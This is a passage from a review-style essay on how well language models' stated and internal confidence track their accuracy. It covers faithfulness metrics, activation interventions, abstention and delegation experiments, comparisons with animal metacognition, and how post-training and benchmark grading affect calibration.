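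The argument uses "confidence" in two senses. Premise 1 is plausible for confidence inside the system, while premise 2 is about the confidence the system states. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the system reports whatever it registers. That premise fails for a shy person who rates every answer low, and it may fail for a model that has learned to write "95" after almost anything. Flat confidence alone is not enough to distinguish this reporting failure from a monitoring failure. Servajean and Servajean point out that a system that acts alone only has to estimate its uncertainty, while one that advises people also has to report it.

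### The argument from informative confidence

The opposite argument starts from the models whose confidence does carry information:

1. The model's stated confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.
2. This could happen only if the number drew on an internal state that registers how likely the model is to be wrong.
3. Therefore, stated confidence reflects internal uncertainty.

Premise 1 is true of many models, including the three that Servajean and Servajean tested. Premise 2 is much less certain. Everything a model writes depends on its internal state, but that state may reflect only how hard the question looks, which any reader could judge.

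Suppose a model answers 50 easy-looking questions and 50 hard-looking ones, and gets 45 of the easy-looking ones and 25 of the hard-looking ones right. Someone who has never seen the model or its answers assigns 95% confidence to each easy-looking question and 60% to each hard-looking one. These estimates have an AUROC of 0.74, about the same as for many of the models and people in earlier sections. The model's stated confidence would be evidence of internal uncertainty only if it contained information that this person could not get from the questions alone.

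### Measuring faithful calibration

One way to look for a reporting failure is to compare what a model expresses with its internal uncertainty, leaving aside whether the answer is right. Agreement between the two is called faithful calibration. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a score for it that later studies have adopted. For each claim in a reply, they compare two numbers. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim, going only by how the reply words it. Internal confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that do not contradict the claim. A second language model estimates both, and the score is:

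faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose a model says without hedging that a carriage killed Pierre Curie, but in 4 of 20 further answers it says radiation sickness did. Its decisiveness is 1 and its internal confidence is 0.80, so its faithfulness is 0.80. If it had written "I think a carriage killed him", and readers took that to mean about 75%, its faithfulness would be 0.95. A model that said radiation sickness every time, without hedging, would score 1 even though its answer is wrong.

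A simple average of these scores would favour models that are rarely uncertain, because the average score of a model that never hedges equals its average internal confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore calculate the average within each of ten bands of internal confidence and give every band equal weight. On this measure, called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), a model that never hedges scores 0.5.

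One study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on two sets of factual questions and scored how well their stated confidence matched their internal uncertainty. With an ordinary prompt, the models did not hedge at all, even when their repeated answers disagreed, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain made little difference in most cases. The highest score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the two sets.

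Yona and colleagues treat a cMFG of 0.5 as the score of a model whose hedging is unrelated to its internal confidence. But a model that expressed 50% confidence in everything would convey no information and still score much higher. The gap between its decisiveness and its internal confidence would average 0.25 across the ten bands, giving it a score of 0.75, higher than any model in the study. A rise in cMFG may therefore show only that a model hedges more often. The correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence measures whether it hedges the right answers, and Yona and colleagues found that correlation to be weak even in two of the cases with the best scores.

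*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 16 models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on ten datasets. Average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54 without any instruction about uncertainty, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of five prompts that asked for uncertainty, chosen separately for each dataset. The wording of the request made little difference. Liu and colleagues then wrote prompts that tell a model to reflect on its confidence, and these raised cMFG by up to 61%. For the reason above, this increase is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it came from a general rise in hedging.

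### Hedging words on the model's own terms

These scores are based on the assumption that a model uses "perhaps" to mean what a reader would. A model might use the word differently but consistently, so that a reader could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. For each model and dataset, they averaged the model's internal confidence across all sentences containing a given hedge, again measuring confidence by agreement among repeated answers. If sentences containing "I think" have an average internal confidence of 0.7, then "I think" means 0.7 for that model on that dataset.

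They then used these meanings to predict the model's internal confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one. A user who had learned from trivia questions how GPT-5 expresses confidence could therefore badly misjudge its confidence in mathematics.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but also one of the narrowest ranges of meanings. If all of a model's hedges go with nearly the same internal confidence, predicting that confidence is easy and the choice of hedge conveys little. Most models kept their hedges in a similar order from one dataset to another, but much of this consistency came from counting the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. When Liu and Cohan left that category out, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86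 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. These two models distinguish fairly reliably between hedging and not hedging, but poorly between one hedge and another.

### Stated numbers and token probabilities

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number avoids having to interpret hedges such as "probably". In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight tasks with fixed answer options. They compared each rating with the token probability of the option the model had chosen. Fixed options kept that probability from being split among different wordings of the same answer, as can happen with open-ended answers.

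Zhang and colleagues averaged stated confidence and token probability separately for each combination of model, task and prompt, and found a correlation of 0.48 between the averages. Across individual questions within a combination, the correlation averaged only 0.135, so token probability accounted for about 2% of the variation in stated confidence. The higher figure arises mostly because models with post-training have higher averages on both measures. Among those models alone, the correlation between averages was practically zero.

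The correlation is weak partly because the signals vary so little. If a model has a token probability near 1 for most answers and rates most of them 9 or 10, few differences are left to correlate. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, which passes on only part of the internal signal. Prompts that began with criticism or approval could raise the ratings without bringing them closer to the token probabilities.

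Even the small correlation of 0.135 may overstate how directly the ratings depend on token probability. Suppose the ratings and token probabilities both average 0.9 for right answers and 0.6 for wrong ones, but are unrelated within each group. They will still correlate across all answers, because both are higher when the answer is right. A better test would calculate the correlation separately for right and wrong answers, which holds accuracy fixed.

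The size of the measured mismatch also depends on how the confidence scale is treated. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 831 answers by whether stated and behavioural confidence were above or below 0.5. Stated confidence was low and behavioural confidence high in 90 answers, and the reverse was true in 9. The cut-off produced most of this imbalance, because recalibration had kept stated confidence below 0.5 in eight of the nine experimental conditions. The imbalance is therefore weak evidence of a tendency to hedge too much. Without a cut-off, stated confidence was on average 0.006 lower than behavioural confidence, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.114. Recalibration may have removed a general tendency towards high or low ratings, which would leave only the variation from one answer to the next.

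Internal uncertainty is harder to define for models trained to reason before answering, because each step depends on the ones before it. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the confidence these models express in words with three internal measures, based on token probabilities, hidden states and agreement among sampled responses. It concludes that reasoning does not automatically make models express their confidence more faithfully, and that prompts that improve faithfulness in other models do not improve it in reasoning models.

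A weak correlation between a model's stated confidence and the agreement among its repeated answers does not prove that the model is withholding information. Agreement is measured across many answers, and the model generates each one without access to the others. The token probabilities that produce the disagreement are computed inside the model, but the later steps that generate its stated confidence may not use them.

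### Information about errors that the report leaves out

Researchers can show a reporting failure only by finding information about correctness inside the model that is missing from its stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* compares token probabilities with stated confidence on the same multiple-choice answers from Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, all answering without reasoning. The AUROC for predicting correctness was between 0.62 and 0.80 for token probabilities, between 0.51 and 0.68 for stated numbers, and between 0.53 and 0.65 for a scale of ten labelled classes. When the study combined all three signals to predict which answers were right, the stated ratings added a median of only 2% of the explained variance beyond what the token probabilities captured.

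This is good evidence against the argument from flat confidence, at least for these models. Someone who saw only the stated ratings would underestimate how much information about errors the models contain. But the result might not hold for every way of comparing the signals. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better, even when the answers are identical.

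Stated confidence also contained information that the token probabilities did not. After the abstention study removed what the two had in common, the remaining part of stated confidence was almost useless for identifying right answers, but it still predicted whether the model would later stand by an answer or withdraw it. The ratings may therefore reflect a real internal state, but one related more to committing to an answer than to whether the answer is right.

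Probes could in principle find information that neither signal shows. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) concludes from earlier research that uninformative ratings are a readout failure, meaning that the signal exists but the process that generates the number does not transmit it. It relies partly on Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that, in the models they studied, the direction in activation space that indicates whether an answer is right is perpendicular to the direction that indicates stated confidence, so moving along one does not change the position along the other. This is consistent with a readout failure, but activations have thousands of dimensions, and two randomly chosen directions in such a space are also nearly perpendicular. The signals for correctness and stated confidence could also rise and fall together across real answers even if their directions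 are perpendicular.

Other results suggest that a model's internal state does not always contain much information about whether its answer will be right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined Gemma 3 27B after it had read a multiple-choice question and its options but before it answered. The activations at that point contained information about stated confidence that token probabilities lacked, and information about token probabilities that stated confidence lacked, so both seem to be partial readouts of a richer state. Yet a probe that used this state to predict whether the answer would be right had an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for token-based confidence.

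A probe that succeeds on one set of questions may also fail on others. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which probes generalised poorly. A model also doesn't always use the information a probe can find. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues could read both correctness and stated confidence from positions in the text where changing the activations had no effect on the model's rating. Information can be present in a system without anything in the system monitoring it, just as a person's pulse can show that she is nervous even if she doesn't notice.

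### Whether a model can predict its own errors better than another model can

If confidence reflects only a question's visible difficulty, an outsider with the same evidence should judge a model's answers as well as the model does. A model has what researchers call privileged access if it has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the standard test. Two models train on identical data about how one of them behaves. If that model then predicts that behaviour better than the other does, it must be drawing on something besides the data.

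That study trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's reply. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the study found no sign of privileged access. However, the test concerned behaviour in general, and a model that cannot predict its replies to altered prompts could still detect mistakes in the replies it gives.

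*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested whether models predict their own errors better than other models do, using models from five families with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Models trained on their own record of right and wrong answers did not consistently predict their own correctness better than other models trained on the same record. This held whether the predictor was given the answer or only the question. Because training might overwrite any information a model has about itself, the study also compared five target models and five predictors without this training, and again found that models had no systematic advantage in predicting their own correctness.

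These results count against the argument from informative confidence. Moran and Whiting found that a model's confidence tracks another model's performance about as well as its own. Together, these findings suggest that much of a model's stated confidence reflects knowledge of which questions and answers are doubtful in general. However, Kadavath and colleagues found a small advantage for self-prediction in 2022.

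The test can also miss self-knowledge. A stronger model may be able to answer a question correctly, so it can detect a weaker model's mistake without any information about that model. This may outweigh a real advantage that the weaker model has in judging its own answers. If two models make the same mistakes, neither can have an advantage. The most informative questions are those that two models of similar overall ability answer differently, because general difficulty cannot explain which model is right.

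### Changing the activations behind a rating

The experiments described so far only compare signals. Researchers who can edit a model's activations can also test what causes its stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and an answer it had produced earlier, followed by a line break and instructions to rate its confidence. A model processes each part of a text using only what comes before it, so the instructions could not affect its processing at the line break.

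They calculated the average difference between the model's activations before high ratings and before low ratings. Adding this difference at the line break raised the model's confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. The same change worked at the colon just before the rating, but mainly in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect one token after the line break or at the point just before the answer.

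This experiment alone is slightly circular, because the edit came from activations that already went with high and low ratings. A second experiment took the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and put them at the line break after a high-confidence answer to a different question. The rating fell, though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Swapping in activations from another high-confidence answer did not produce this drop, so the activations carried over a level of confidence and not merely the content of another answer.

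In a third experiment, Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the model's representation of the answer, which reduced its confidence to the lowest class. Restoring only the activations at the line break partly restored the confidence. They also blocked attention between parts of the text. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, whereas blocking it from the colon to the line break changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer as soon as it has finished, store the result, and retrieve it when the prompt asks for a rating.

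The blocking result appeared only with a short prompt. With a longer one, blocking the colon's access to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also passed through the hundred or so tokens in between. The main results from the line break held on two other datasets and in Qwen 2.5 7B. They mostly held in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering, but its information was spread over the reasoning text, and disrupting the line break alone had little effect.

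The model stores more than its token probabilities. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38% in the same analysis and about 75% in another. The comparison favours the activations, since a probe can use thousands of numbers from them, but the intervention results support the same conclusion. Changing the activations from which the model produced the answer's first token did not affect its ratings.

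In 2025, Steyvers and Peters suggested that language models may not separately evaluate their own answers unless a prompt asks them to. But Gemma 3, at least, seems to form such an evaluation without being asked. This answers part of the objection to the argument from informative confidence, because the rating depends on an internal state that evaluates the particular answer. It doesn't show that only Gemma could make this evaluation. The evaluation also isn't especially accurate, since Gemma's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for average token probability.

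### Inference from cues in people

If a model's confidence is based on how well its answer seems to fit the question, as Kumaran and colleagues suggest, then that confidence is an inference from cues. On Koriat's account, people also infer their confidence from cues, so this alone does not make a model different in kind from a person.

People and models can be compared more precisely by whether their confidence rests on private cues, which are available only to the one answering. Steyvers and Peters describe introspection as relying on privileged access to one's own thoughts, which separates judging oneself from judging others. A person who answers "Biwa" can tell how quickly the name came to mind, while someone reading the transcript cannot. This cue is not wholly private, though, since people also use response time to judge how confident someone else is.

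A model that reads its own answer after the same text ends up with the same activations as if it had just written it, so Kumaran and colleagues could insert an earlier answer into the prompt. For a person, reading an old answer is quite different from having just struggled to find it. A model has no memory of producing an answer beyond the text and the activations that can be recomputed from it. If a model has any privileged access, it must lie in how its own network responds to the words. A copy of the model would respond in the same way but a different model would not, so tests of privileged access have to compare different models.

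Steyvers and Peters also cite evidence that models are worse than people at separating their own beliefs from other people's when interpreting uncertain statements. A model asked how sure it is might therefore partly estimate how sure a typical writer would be. People do this too when they judge a question by its apparent difficulty, so models and people may differ only in degree.

### What matters to a user

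For someone deciding which answers to check, it does not matter where a confidence figure comes from as long as it predicts errors. In the example of the 100 easy-looking and hard-looking questions, the outsider's ratings are useful even though they involve no monitoring. A user should likewise prefer a separate program to the model's own rating if the program predicts errors better, and *Generalized Correctness Models* aims to build such predictors from records of past answers. On this view, faithfulness has no value of its own. A model that faithfully expresses complete certainty in a common misconception misleads its user more than one that hedges for no good reason.

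This is a sound way to choose between confidence signals when the user can test them on questions like the ones they will ask. Where the figure comes from matters when the questions change. Suppose the user asks only the 50 hard-looking questions, half of which the model gets right. The outsider's rating is 60% for all of them, so its AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.5. A rating based on signs of error in each answer could still separate the 25 right answers from the 25 wrong ones.

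## Confidence in action: abstaining, revising and informing others

People and models also show confidence through choices, such as whether to answer a question or skip it. A choice does not depend on how someone uses a percentage scale, so it can reveal information that a stated percentage does not. Psychologists developed this way of measuring confidence for animals, which cannot say how sure they are.

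### The uncertainty response in animals

*Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* describes the basic method. A monkey learns to sort stimuli that vary along a continuum, such as patches that are bright or dim, and makes most of its mistakes near the boundary. The experimenter then adds a third response that skips the trial, so the monkey gets neither the reward for a correct answer nor the punishment for a wrong one. Monkeys can use this response mainly on the trials they are most likely to get wrong.

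The method does not require language, but the monkey may skip for a simpler reason than self-monitoring. It has earned the fewest rewards on patches of medium brightness, so it might have learned to treat "medium" as a third category. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these results.

In memory tests, difficulty depends on what the monkey remembers as well as what is on the screen. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment by Hampton in which macaques had to pick out a picture they had seen earlier. On some trials they could skip the test for a less preferred food. They skipped more often after long delays, and when they did take the test after a long delay, they still did well. Learning to skip after any long wait could explain part of this, but monkeys also tended to skip when the experimenter had shown them no picture to remember, according to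 the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024).

The most useful comparison is between tests a monkey chose to take and tests it had to take after the same delay. If the monkey skips tests when its memory is weak, it should be more accurate on the tests it chose.

Monkeys can also bet on their answers. Kornell, Son and Terrace had rhesus monkeys pick a familiar picture from nine and then touch one of two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward after a right answer and nothing after a wrong one, while the low-confidence icon brought a small reward either way. If the small reward is half the large one, the high-confidence icon earns more on average when the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right. The monkeys chose it more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

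Servajean and Servajean describe David Louapre's Eleusis Benchmark, a game in which a language model plays cards to discover a hidden rule and decides after each card whether to commit to a guess. The model loses points for wrong guesses and for taking longer to find the rule. Louapre found that some models played recklessly and others cautiously, but a cautious model may either have less confidence in its guesses or require more confidence before it commits.

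### Declining to answer

A model's choice is still generated text, but the experimenter can score its consequences without treating it as a description of the model's state. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. It then received the same questions with a fifth option, which was to decline. The table compares the results with what would have happened had it declined the same number of questions at random.

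| Condition | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 637 | 363 | 0 |
| Could decline | 300 | 134 | 566 |
| Declining at random | 276 | 158 | 566 |

GPT-4o was correct on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything, so it was only slightly selective in which questions it declined. On a separate set of questions, its token-based confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If this confidence was equally informative here, GPT-4o would have been over 90% accurate had it answered only the 434 questions with the highest confidence.

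The researchers modelled the probability of declining from GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, before it could decline:

P(decline) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Difficulty was GPT-4o's average accuracy on the question over 20 runs with the options in different orders. Confidence had about ten times as much effect on whether GPT-4o declined to answer as difficulty or any other question feature tested. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%, and each 10-percentage-point rise in confidence made it about 12 percentage points less likely to decline. But confidence alone explained only a modest part of the choices, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

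To test whether confidence causes this behaviour, the researchers edited the activations of Gemma 3 27B. As in the earlier experiments on this model's confidence ratings, they added or subtracted the average difference between its high-confidence and low-confidence activations. Gemma declined to answer 28.2% of questions without editing, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

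This evidence is weaker than it appears. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. An edit that widens this gap will make the model decline less often, whether or not it changes any estimate of being right. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from declining to answering, but measured that shift with the same two probabilities that determine the choice.

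In another experiment, the models were told to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first round affected its choices about as much as the threshold did. Adding that confidence to a statistical model that predicted these choices from the threshold alone raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24.

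When GPT-4o was 80% confident, the instruction required it to answer at any threshold below 80%, but it was already declining half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma rarely declined until the researchers rewrote the prompt. They tried 20 versions and kept the one that made Gemma decline most often at a threshold of 100%, so its result may depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

Token-based and stated confidence each helped to predict whether a model would decline to answer in all four models the study analysed (GPT-4o, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen), but stated confidence was again the worse predictor of which answers were right.

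### Medical questions without a right option

In GPT-4o's first test of declining to answer, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Declining could therefore mean either "I do not know" or "none of these is right". The medical test MetaMedQA includes questions whose correct option is missing and questions that cannot be answered. *Large Language Models Lack Essential Metacognition for Reliable Medical Reasoning* (Griot et al., 2025) used this test and found that models often gave confident answers even when the correct option was missing.

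The preprint *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeats the test with two OpenAI models on all 1,373 questions. Recall in the table is the share of each kind of question that the model identified correctly.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Mean confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
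| Recall of missing answers | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recall of unanswerable questions | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 did much better on every measure, but it still failed to detect about a third of the missing answers, and its mean confidence in wrong answers remained high. GPT-4.1 nano is a small model, so the comparison does not show how much models have improved in general since Griot and colleagues' study. Recall is also hard to interpret without the matching false alarm rate, because a model that always chose "none of the above" would detect every missing answer.

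Noticing that the right answer is missing is partly a test of medical knowledge. Someone who knows the right diagnosis can see that it is not listed, while someone with less knowledge but good insight may only know that she is unsure. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports an experiment by Bedi and colleagues, who replaced the right option with "None of the other answers" in 68 clinical questions. Accuracy fell by 26.5 percentage points for Claude 3.5 and 36.8 for GPT-4o, and by less for reasoning models. The models may have relied on familiar patterns, but the altered questions are also harder, because the model has to rule out all the other options instead of recognising one right answer.

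### Passing a question to a teammate

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted the method used with animals into the Delegate Game. A model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate. Before the game starts, the model sees how the teammate did on other questions. Ackerman argues that a model's descriptions of itself are hard to trust because its training text is full of people describing their own thoughts. Passing a question to a teammate is a less familiar way to express doubt, so the model has less to imitate.

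He tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on science and general-knowledge questions. Each model had already answered the same questions in a separate test, which showed where it tended to go wrong. He then calculated how closely each model's choices in the game correlated with these results, after allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as the question's topic and length. The correlation was significant for many models, and newer models generally did better, but the highest correlation was only 0.3.

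Some of the weakness came from the confidence signal itself. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the spread of the model's token probabilities in the earlier test, the correlation rose to nearly 0.5 for the best model. He also controlled for each model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer, for the models that revealed these probabilities. This helps check whether a model is only judging how hard a question looks to others, although its estimate of what people know may be poor.

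In the game and in the test where GPT-4o could decline to answer, the model chose its next token from a set that included both the answers and the option to pass or decline. A model unsure which answer to give spreads its probability among them, so passing may be the most likely token even if nothing in the model has evaluated its uncertainty. Ackerman tested this by having models choose only between "answer" and "delegate", and found that they could still succeed.

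The models also misjudged some signs of difficulty. For example, several were more likely to pass on questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on these. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too many questions themselves. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of the better teammate alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

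### Adjusting to risk

Servajean and Servajean tested whether models change their answers when one kind of mistake is more dangerous than the other. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral the sentiment, speech-or-writing and deleted-word tasks from their M-ratio experiments. In separate conditions, they labelled one answer high-risk, labelled the other high-risk, or mentioned no risk in the prompt. A model that adjusts to the risk should move its criterion c, the cut-off between the two answers, so that it needs stronger evidence before giving the high-risk answer.

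Each model had three comparisons on each task, for a total of 27. The criterion moved significantly in the right direction in 25 of them, although three of these shifts may have been too small to matter in practice. GPT-5 was the most consistent, with significant shifts in all nine of its comparisons. Its criterion was always below −0.6 with one warning and above 0.6 with the other.

These results show that the models adjusted to risk, but not that they used their uncertainty about each answer to do so. Servajean and Servajean calculated c from the total number of each kind of response, so a model could shift c by giving the dangerous answer less often, regardless of which sentences were doubtful.

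That strategy should also reduce d′. Suppose a model with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0 has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 for the dangerous answer. If it switches a random 30% of its dangerous answers to the safe one, the rates fall to 0.59 and 0.11, its criterion rises to 0.50, and its d′ falls to about 1.45. If it instead switches the dangerous answers with the weakest evidence until its criterion reaches 0.50, the rates fall to 0.69 and 0.07, and d′ stays at 2.

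d′ changed clearly in only 4 of the 27 comparisons, so random switching probably does not explain most of the results. GPT-5 was the most consistent model but had the least stable d′, with three of the four clear changes, including a 41% difference between two conditions on the deleted-word task.

A model could switch its answers in the weakest cases without estimating its chance of being wrong. After a warning about the answer "positive", it could apply a stricter definition of "positive". Servajean and Servajean do not claim that the models monitor themselves. A better test would measure confidence in each answer without a warning, then check whether, among sentences that look equally positive, the answers that change after a warning are those with the lowest confidence.

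### Changing an answer after contradiction

Confidence should also affect how easily someone changes their mind. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. The models then received advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. The prompt showed the model its first answer in some cases and hid it in others. Hiding the answer is impossible with people because they remember what they said.

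Bayes' rule gives the ideal response to contradiction. If p is the confidence in the first answer and q is the adviser's accuracy, the new confidence should be:

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63%. It should still keep its answer, because an ideal observer changes its answer only if its initial confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy.

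Gemma 3 12B changed its answer far too readily when its first answer was hidden. The next table shows the confidence below which it changed its answer more than half the time.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy provides no information on a question with two options, yet Gemma usually changed its answer if its confidence was below 77% and such an adviser contradicted it. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, Kumaran and colleagues estimate that contradicting advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have. In the example above, that would reduce its confidence from 80% to 37% and change its answer. The ratio is hard to interpret when the ideal change is close to zero, but Gemma's final confidence was also 30 percentage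 points too low on average. Advice that agreed with Gemma changed its confidence by close to the ideal amount.

Showing Gemma its first answer made it less likely to change that answer. With blank advice, it never changed its answer, and its confidence was 21 points too high. Contradicting advice changed 39% of its answers, compared with 85% when the first answer was hidden. In a separate test with very easy questions, Gemma changed a displayed answer far more often when the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one, so it was not simply copying the answer it was shown.

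In an ordinary conversation, the model can see its earlier answer, so its tendency to hold on to that answer operates alongside its tendency to overreact to contradiction. The two biases partly cancelled out in this experiment, leaving Gemma's confidence about 9 points too high after contradiction. That average may hide errors in both directions, and a stronger challenge could change the balance between the biases. GPT-4o showed both biases. The researchers could confirm only the tendency to hold on in o1-preview, because they had no access to its token probabilities.

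Ackerman also hid models' earlier answers, told them that those answers had been wrong and asked for different ones. To succeed, a model had to predict what it would have said and avoid it. Many models changed their answers more often than after a neutral prompt, but at best about half as often as they should have. Other factors, such as added randomness, could explain most of the successes, but not those of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

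### Readers' trust and joint decisions

People who use a model's answers have to judge its reliability from what it writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) had people read models' answers with explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

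Both gaps narrowed when the team reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. The new wording improved both the level of people's trust and their ability to spot errors, so this result does not show whether calibration or sensitivity matters more for joint decisions.

Suppose a reader has a 75% chance of getting any question right on her own, and can consult the model from the earlier table of 100 answers. The model is right 88% of the time when it states 90% confidence, but less than 75% of the time at lower levels. If she accepts its 51 answers at 90% and answers the other 49 questions herself, she should get about 82 right, compared with 75 on her own and 70 for the model.

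If every answer from the model instead comes with 70% confidence, she has no reason to prefer its answer to her own, so she gets 75 right. If the labels are the 99%, 98% and 97% from the earlier example and she takes them at face value, she accepts every answer and gets only 70 right. Once she has learned from the model's record how often answers with each label are right, she can get 82 again.

Sensitivity therefore makes the improvement possible, while calibration lets a new user benefit without first studying the model's past answers. For someone who consults a model once about a medical decision, poor calibration may do more harm than low sensitivity. Sensitivity matters more to a hospital that can check thousands of past answers, because the hospital can correct the calibration on its own.

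The improvement also depends on the reader and the model making different mistakes. Suppose the reader still gets 75% right overall, but only 60% on the 49 questions where the model's confidence is low and about 89% on the rest. The model would then be no more accurate than she is on the questions where it is most confident, and using its confidence to decide when to accept its answers would not raise her score.

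## How training changes the link between confidence and accuracy

A hospital can correct a model's calibration using the model's past answers, without changing the model. Developers can also train the model, which can make its confidence more or less informative depending on what the training rewards.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated token probabilities, for reasons Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Pretraining minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that followed. Suppose a model gives each of a group of continuations a probability of 80%, but only 70% of them turn out to be right. Lowering the probability to 70% would reduce the average loss from 0.639 to 0.611, so a model whose training has reached a minimum should not still make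 such a simple error.

The argument covers only this simple kind of miscalibration. A calibrated model can still make many mistakes. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Post-training can undo this calibration. The best-known example is GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 report on the model plotted its probabilities for multiple-choice answers against how often those answers were right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its replies, but much less well afterwards. The curves don't show whether GPT-4 lost information about its mistakes. If reinforcement learning made the probabilities more extreme but kept them in the same order, the AUROC would not have changed.

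Post-training can damage calibration when its objective stops rewarding accurate probabilities, but it does not always do so. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The pretrained version and a version trained to imitate example replies were better calibrated than one also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Imitation training uses the same loss as pretraining, but preference training does not. In models that accept images, *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that fine-tuning improved calibration more often than it harmed it.

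Training on human preferences can also reward overconfidence directly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and reward models trained on their choices favor such answers too. A reward model can then score a plausible made-up answer higher than an admission of ignorance.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The differing dates showed that the model was uncertain, but none of its replies indicated this.

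Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average if it guesses and none if it abstains, so the best strategy is always to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting ignorance.

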